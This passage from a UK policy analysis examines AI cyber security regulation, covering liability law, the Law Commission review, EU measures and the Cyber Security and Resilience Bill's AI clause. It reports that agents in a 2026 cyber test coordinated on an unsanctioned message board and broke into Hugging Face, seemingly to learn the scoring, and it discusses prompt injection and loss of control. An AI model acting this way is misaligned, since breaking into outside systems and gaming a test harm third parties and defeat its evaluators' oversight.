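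A code can also protect a defendant. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), textile workers with damaged hearing sued over factory noise. Their employers had kept the noise within the limit in a 1972 government code. The Supreme Court held that an ordinary employer could reasonably rely on that limit until better knowledge became available.

These cases suggest that an AI firm would have to explain why it ignored a "shall" provision, while a firm that met every such provision would have a respectable defence. The compliant firm could still be negligent if it knew of a danger the Code did not mention. The Code would carry less weight if most competent firms did not follow it, or if the provision at issue required only "appropriate" controls. Deloitte's *Secure by design* describes the Software Security Code as the baseline "reasonably expected" of software suppliers, but no English court appears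 to have applied either code in this way.

A claimant with evidence of carelessness still faces the other obstacles. The energy customer could prove that the supplier broke the Code and still lose a negligence claim because the supplier owed them no duty of care.

### The Law Commission's review

The Law Commission, an independent body that recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, is reviewing product liability. Baker McKenzie notes that the review began on 31 July 2025, ten days after Parliament passed a new product safety law that did not reform strict liability. The Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) describes the 1987 Act as "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI.

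It opened a consultation on 8 October 2026, which runs until 14 January 2027. According to the Law Commission's *Product liability*, its provisional proposals include:

- treating software and AI systems as products, however the supplier delivers them
- compensating people for the destruction or corruption of data
- presuming in some cases that a product was defective, unless the producer proves otherwise
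- keeping the existing defences, with updates for digital products.

The presumption matters for AI because a victim can rarely examine a model or its training data. The proposals would help someone whose files an AI agent deleted after an attack, but would do less for the energy customer, because a leak does not destroy or corrupt data.

The Law Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027. Its recommendations would take effect only if ministers accepted them and Parliament legislated. The Commission has said that civil liability for AI could become a separate project (Law Commission (2025)).

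### The European Union's choice

The EU has relied much more on binding law, although it abandoned the one proposal that dealt specifically with liability for AI.

| EU measure | What it does | Position on 5 December 2026 | Nearest UK equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Requires makers of software and connected devices to build in security and fix flaws | Duty to report exploited flaws since 11 September 2026; main duties from 11 December 2027 | The 2022 Act for consumer devices; a voluntary code for software |
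| Product Liability Directive (2024) | Lets individuals claim for harm from defective software without proving fault | Covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 | Consumer Protection Act 1987 |
| AI Liability Directive | Would have made it easier to prove fault and causation in claims about AI | The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal, and later withdrew it | Ordinary negligence law |

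The Cyber Resilience Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of global turnover, whichever is higher. As The Record points out, the Act does not create an EU-wide system of civil liability. It also excludes most services that run only in the cloud, which limits its effect on hosted AI models.

The Product Liability Directive does provide compensation. Courts will consider a product's cyber security when deciding whether the product is defective, and a manufacturer remains liable even if a hacker contributed to the damage. Manufacturers can also be liable for failing to supply security updates. The Directive covers injury, damage to property and lost or corrupted private data, but not purely financial loss or a breach of privacy. The energy customer could not use it either.

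These laws weaken DSIT's argument about international alignment. DSIT wanted countries to agree on a baseline before it regulated, but the EU, the UK's largest trading partner, has already legislated. British firms that sell covered products there will have to comply whatever the UK decides. Product liability rules may also differ within the UK, since CMS's *Product Liability reform* reported that Northern Ireland would adopt the new Directive by 9 December 2026.

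### The case for liability

The economic argument is that customers cannot tell a secure product from an insecure one, so they won't pay extra for security, and a firm that invests in it loses out to cheaper rivals. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 using the market for second-hand cars, and the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson applied it to software in 2001. In DSIT's survey, most businesses either expected no particular security features from AI companies or were unsure, which fits the argument.

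According to The Record, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, compared insecure software to pollution because the company that causes the damage leaves others to pay for it. He said that "we know how to build secure products and services" and that liability would return the cost to the companies responsible. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, complained to MPs that suppliers sell security features such as multifactor authentication as "premium add-ons".

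In November 2025 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee called for liability for software developers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Report Proposes Liability For Software Provider Insecurity*, the committee's central proposal was a law requiring firms to follow the principles of the Software Security Code, with enforcement agencies penalising those that fell short. This is a statutory duty rather than liability, and fines would give firms a reason to improve without compensating anyone.

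In February 2026 the government kept to its market-led approach, according to Beyond the Vote's *Toward a new doctrine for economic security* (2026). It fully accepted only four of the committee's 25 recommendations. In a Commons debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), the committee complained that its proposals on software had not been "really heard".

### Three objections

Opponents of liability argue that nobody has settled what a careful AI developer should do. This argument was strong in 2023, but the Code has since weakened it. Courts also apply "reasonable care" to new activities even when no complete set of rules exists. However, much of the Code is vague, and assessors have no agreed method for testing compliance. Strict liability would avoid arguments about care, but courts would have to decide how secure people are entitled to expect a chatbot to be.

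Cost is a more serious objection for small firms. A start-up that builds on a large company's model might have to compensate its customers but be unable to recover the money because of the large company's terms. Lawmakers could restrict such terms or let victims claim directly from the large company. Insurance would also help, though insurers have little experience of pricing these risks. Open-source developers are easier to protect. The Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and the UK government had already decided in 2024 to place responsibility on companies that sell software rather than on unpaid volunteers.

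The remaining objection is that some AI flaws may have no complete fix. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), the NCSC concluded that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database carries it out. Programmers can prevent this by marking whatever a visitor types as data, so that the database never runs it as a command, but language models have no equivalent safeguard.

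It would be unfair to hold a developer liable for a prompt injection that nobody could have prevented. But the NCSC also explained how to limit the damage, advising developers to restrict what a model can do after reading untrusted text, to monitor for suspicious activity, and to avoid language models where the remaining risk is unacceptable. A law requiring reasonable care could require these measures.

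## The 2026 move towards binding rules on AI agents

The government cannot easily find out how many firms follow the Code, because DSIT set up no register or certificate and firms don't have to tell anyone whether they have adopted the provisions. Firms can more easily show a general commitment to cyber security. DSIT's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026) reported that ministers have invited businesses to sign a Cyber Resilience Pledge. It also reported growth in Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic protections such as firewalls and prompt updates. But a firm can hold that certificate without having checked its training data or limited what its AI systems can do.

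The government also does not appear to have said who is now responsible for the Code. It is probably the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), which took over cyber security policy when DSIT was broken up. The September newsletter had DCMS in its title, but the government's website still listed DSIT as the publisher. Hansard's *Digital Government (Disclosure of Information) Regulations 2026* (2026) lists Liz Lloyd, the cyber security minister, as a minister in two departments, one of them the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, makes his statements from the Cabinet Office.

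### Break-ins and warnings

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little human supervision. The independent evaluator METR published its findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

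This case falls largely outside AI security as the Code uses the term, because nobody had poisoned the agents' training data or given them a malicious prompt. Some of the Code's provisions, such as those on limiting a system's access and logging its actions, would still help, but DSIT wrote them mainly with outside attackers in mind.

The security agencies had warned about both kinds of danger. In October 2025 the head of MI5, Ken McCallum, spoke of future risks from autonomous systems that might evade human control. PauseAI UK (2026), which campaigns for a pause in developing the most advanced AI, quoted McCallum in evidence to MPs, along with the NCSC's May 2025 assessment that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks. Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026) listed an international warning about the use of agentic AI among the developments of May 2026.

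In its starkest warning, issued in November, the NCSC said it expected AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years, and blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations with old weaknesses that AI could find and exploit (NCSC's *Cyber chief*, 2026). The warning could not have prompted the AI clause, which ministers had tabled a month earlier. It also concerned criminals and hostile states using AI, so it supports stronger cyber security rules in general more than rules on a firm's own AI agents.

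### What ministers announced in October

On 12 October Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that the government "cannot rely solely" on AI companies to judge how dangerous their systems are and keep them under control. He said the government must prepare for serious incidents in which agents "behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions". He did not mention Hugging Face, so the break-in's influence on the policy is an inference, though a reasonable one. Collins (2026), in *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*, reported that Narayan wanted more done about unauthorised activity by AI agents.

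Narayan announced three main measures:

- Government departments would make more use of advanced AI to find their own security flaws. Two pilots had already found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities in 18 departments.
- Officials would plan how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. They expected such an incident to spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually prepare for.
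- Ministers would consider strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then in the House of Lords.

The third measure marked the change of approach. Ministers wanted to look at how firms could report near misses and reduce AI-driven risk, and how others could learn from AI incidents. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), they also wanted essential services to have better protection against "loss of control", in which autonomous systems evade human oversight.

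Much of the policy on the most advanced models remained voluntary. Narayan said that the AI Security Institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after weeks of work with developers and the US government to keep its pre-release access. PauseAI UK had already pointed to a weakness in this arrangement: Google DeepMind did not give the Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it in 2025. Narayan told companies that could not control a system's risks, "do not release the system", but he announced no power to stop them.

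In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the task to regulating factories. He said early laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state could not enforce them until it appointed inspectors in 1833. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

The trade press differed on how significant the plans were. Muncaster (2026) called them "sweeping" in the headline, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, but described the changes to the law as "tweaks". Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, asked whether the pledges went far enough.

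### The NIS regime and the Bill

The Bill would amend the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which require firms that run essential services to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage cyber risks. This wording is as loose as much of the Code's, but a regulator can investigate a firm, disagree with its judgement and fine it.

The Bill would extend the regime to more kinds of firm:

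| Group | Examples | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Operators of essential services | Large firms and public bodies in energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure | Regulated since 2018 |
| Digital service providers | Online marketplaces, search engines and cloud services | Regulated since 2018 |
| Data centres | Sites above a size threshold | Added by the Bill |
| Managed service providers | Medium and large firms that run other organisations' IT or security | Added by the Bill |
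| Large load controllers | Firms that manage large flows of electricity to and from smart appliances | Added by the Bill |
| Critical suppliers | Suppliers that a regulator designates one by one | Added by the Bill |

Managed service providers have deep access to their customers' systems, as the minister told the Lords at second reading (Westminster Brief), so an attacker who breaks into one may be able to reach many other organisations. The regime has no separate category for companies that develop AI models, so it does not cover a company simply because it builds them, though one that also sells cloud services may already be a regulated digital service provider.

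The Bill would also speed up reporting. A firm would have to send its regulator an initial notification within 24 hours of becoming aware of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The NCSC would receive both. Digital service providers, managed service providers and data centres would then have to tell the customers the incident had probably harmed. Firms would also have to report some serious breaches that had not yet disrupted a service.

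The Bill as introduced would also change the maximum fine, which is now £17 million. For serious breaches, the maximum would be £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For lesser breaches, it would be £10 million or 2%, again whichever is higher. Because of the turnover percentage, a large multinational could face a maximum many times higher than the current one.

The earlier example of the energy supplier whose assistant leaks customers' bank details shows the effect on AI. If the supplier is large enough for the regime to cover it, it must already manage the cyber risks to its energy service, including those from AI. But it might not have to report the leak under the Bill, because the leak does not threaten anyone's electricity. The supplier's duties would come mainly from data protection law. If the assistant could instead disconnect smart meters, and an attacker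 tricked it into cutting off thousands of homes, the supplier would have to report the incident. The regulator could also ask why an assistant that answers emails was able to disconnect meters.

### Earlier attempts to add AI to the Bill

When ministers introduced the Bill in November 2025, it had no specific rules on AI. PauseAI UK told MPs in January 2026 that this left several gaps. Whether a firm had to report an incident would depend on the incident's effects, such as the number of users affected and how long the disruption lasted. A firm might therefore report an AI failure as an ordinary outage, or not report it at all if staff caught it in time. Another firm using the same model would then learn nothing from it. The NCSC would have no duty to pass details to the AI Security Institute. The Bill also did not require a code of practice for AI in critical infrastructure, even though DSIT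 had already published voluntary guidance.

On 5 February Ben Spencer, a Conservative shadow minister, moved an amendment that used the group's wording (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). It would have made a new kind of AI failure a factor in deciding whether an incident was significant, including when someone had prevented the harm. Narayan's October proposal on near misses closely resembles the amendment.

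PauseAI UK's main concern was that the Bill did not require operators to be able to disable a compromised AI system, or to have another way of running the service if they did. An operator might then have to choose between leaving a dangerous system on and cutting off a service to the public. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a related power that would have let ministers order the shutdown of a data centre, or of the AI systems in it, in an AI emergency (ControlAI, *Alex Sobel's amendment*). *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported that peers also called for an "AI kill switch" in September, but argued that Britain also needed to rely less on foreign technology.

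Sobel's proposed shutdown power was for emergencies in which the operator could not or would not act. PauseAI UK's proposed duty to prepare for a shutdown dealt with a different risk. Patients would suffer, for example, if ministers ordered a hospital to turn off its AI and the staff had no other way to do the work.

### How the AI clause would work

The government tabled its own clause on AI on 19 October, a week after Narayan's statement. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause was meant to help the government find out how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. The Lords agreed to it at report stage on 26 October.

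The clause would place no immediate duty on anyone. It would give ministers a power to make rules later, in four steps:

1. Ministers draft regulations that define the AI systems and incidents in question and set out what operators must do.
2. They consult industry and others on the draft.
3. Parliament votes on the regulations.
4. Once the regulations are in force, regulators can inspect and test systems, and fine firms that break the rules.

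Ministers have not yet decided which products would count as AI agents, what would count as a near miss or how much testing an operator would have to do. They have a good reason to leave these details until later, because AI changes faster than Parliament can pass Acts. But they are asking Parliament to approve a power before it knows how they will use it. MPs and peers can normally only accept or reject regulations, so they could not correct a poor definition themselves.

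Ministers also tabled the clause late in the Bill's passage. The Bill had completed its main Commons stages on 16 June, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Two Lords committees, one on constitutional matters and the other on the powers that bills give to ministers, had reported on the Bill in July, three months before the clause was tabled.

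Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, made lack of scrutiny a central complaint. Smith predicted that the Lords debate on 26 October would be the only real chance to examine the clause in either House. MPs had another chance on 24 November, when they considered the Lords amendments, but they could not examine the clause line by line in committee, as they had with the rest of the Bill.

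### Does it reach foreign AI companies?

Smith wrote that the clause would let the government regulate AI companies "located anywhere in the world", inspect them and require them to test their models. The government's factsheet, *Agentic AI resilience measures*, presents the rules as duties on the operators that the NIS regime regulates.

The Bill covers the newly regulated kinds of firm if they provide the relevant services in the UK, wherever they are established, according to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. It would therefore cover an American company that runs a large data centre in Britain, but not one that only develops models, unless a regulator designated it as a critical supplier.

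Smith relied on that route, arguing that a developer could become a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model. But use alone would not be enough under the Bill as introduced. The supplier must provide goods or services directly to a regulated firm, and an incident affecting the supplier's systems must be capable of disrupting the firm's service enough to significantly affect the economy or daily life. A company might meet this test if its hosted model helped to run the electricity grid, but would not if the grid operator only used its chatbot to draft press releases.

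The clause is less likely to reach the developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, though Smith thought it could reach them too. If an energy company runs such a model on its own computers, the developer may have no contract with the company and no systems that the company's service relies on.

The clause could therefore reach foreign developers, but they are not its main target. Most of the pressure on them would be indirect. An operator that had to report near misses or test its AI agents would need information from the model's developer, and would probably ask for it in the contract. As with the Code, a large AI company might refuse to change its standard terms for a small operator.

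Smith also objected that regulation could delay the release of models in Britain, which depends on American and Chinese ones. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. Those delays came before the clause, so they cannot show what effect it would have, but they suggest that access is a real concern. Losing access would also harm security, because defenders use the same models to find flaws in their software.

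### What the clause leaves out

The clause would give victims no right to compensation. Regulators could fine an electricity company whose agent caused a blackout, but the fine would not go to the people who lost power. To seek compensation, they would have to rely on the existing law of negligence, contract and product liability, with the difficulties described earlier.

The clause also would not create a general duty on companies that build AI models, or impose the binding requirements that ministers had promised for the most powerful models. It focuses on essential and digital services, so a developer whose model was used only by shops, law firms and private individuals would have no new duties, however insecure the model was.

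A wider amendment from Lord Birt and Lord Londesborough, published by UK Parliament, would have counted anyone who created software for distribution as a digital service provider. This would have brought many AI developers into the regime. It would also have given regulators a vast number of firms to supervise, including some very small ones, unless ministers had set a size threshold.

Most of the public sector is also outside the Bill, which matters because councils and government departments are adopting AI too. The government has a separate action plan for its own cyber security, but PauseAI UK also wanted ministers to report to Parliament on the public sector's resilience.

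### Reactions to the Bill

Lawyers at Travers Smith found the Bill narrower in scope than NIS2, the EU's newer cyber security directive, and less prescriptive about the measures firms must take. That gives firms more freedom but leaves regulators more to decide case by case.

Some peers thought the Bill too weak. In November the Lords National Resilience Committee concluded that it would provide "useful baseline requirements" but that "its scope is limited". The committee asked for wider regulation and for regulators with enough money and staff to enforce it (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). Peers had already defeated the government twice in October, voting for regular reviews of how well the law was working and for a register of foreign states that threaten the UK's cyber security. The reviews are directly relevant to AI because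 the original Bill required ministers to report on the legislation only once every five years, while PauseAI UK had asked for a report every two years.

Peers also debated whether executives should be personally liable, according to SC Media UK's *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill*. An amendment published by UK Parliament would have let regulators take action against a firm's senior executives, including its chief executive, directors and managers. The executives could have made their case before the regulator decided what to do. Supporters of such rules can argue that a large company may treat a fine as a business cost, while a director who faces a personal penalty has a stronger reason to pay for security. The risk is that executives would be liable for AI systems that even specialists cannot fully predict. A fair rule would have to depend on what the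 executive could control, such as whether the firm tested an agent and limited its access.

Business Quarter reported a more practical worry from Exclaimer, which sells email software. A genuine warning about a cyber attack can look like a fraudulent one, since both may tell customers to change their passwords. In a survey for the company, 46% of 1,000 UK adults said they had questioned whether a message was genuine. Exclaimer has a commercial interest in the subject, but the problem is real, and firms will need to give customers a way to check such warnings.

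Ministers had also been adding powers unrelated to AI agents. In August they proposed measures against suppliers linked to hostile states, including a possible ban on buying from them, according to *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026). Such a ban could cover an AI company because of its ownership, even if its product was secure.

### The Bill, the action plan and the Code

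On 5 December 2026 the Bill was not yet law, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons amendments on 7 December. The AI clause was the government's own, so any remaining disagreement between the Houses was more likely to concern the two October defeats.

The National Cyber Action Plan, the government's strategy for protecting the wider economy, had not been published either. It was originally due by the end of 2025. Ministers postponed it in July 2026, when Keir Starmer resigned as prime minister, and it missed a later target of mid-November. Officials were aiming for 9 December, according to *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (Martin, 2026). On 3 December the government said only that the plan would appear later that month and would ban schools, councils and hospitals from paying ransoms to hackers (Cabinet Office, *Government to make UK hardest place in the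 world to conduct ransomware*, 2026).

The Bill as introduced gave the Code no role, and ETSI did not publish EN 304 223 until a month later. Ministers could still copy some provisions from either text into the AI regulations, as they did with the code for connected devices, or draw on them in a code of practice for regulated firms, which the Bill allows them to issue. The provisions on limiting access, testing before deployment and logging would suit AI agents well. Ministers would need to write new rules on near misses and on agents that go wrong without an attacker.
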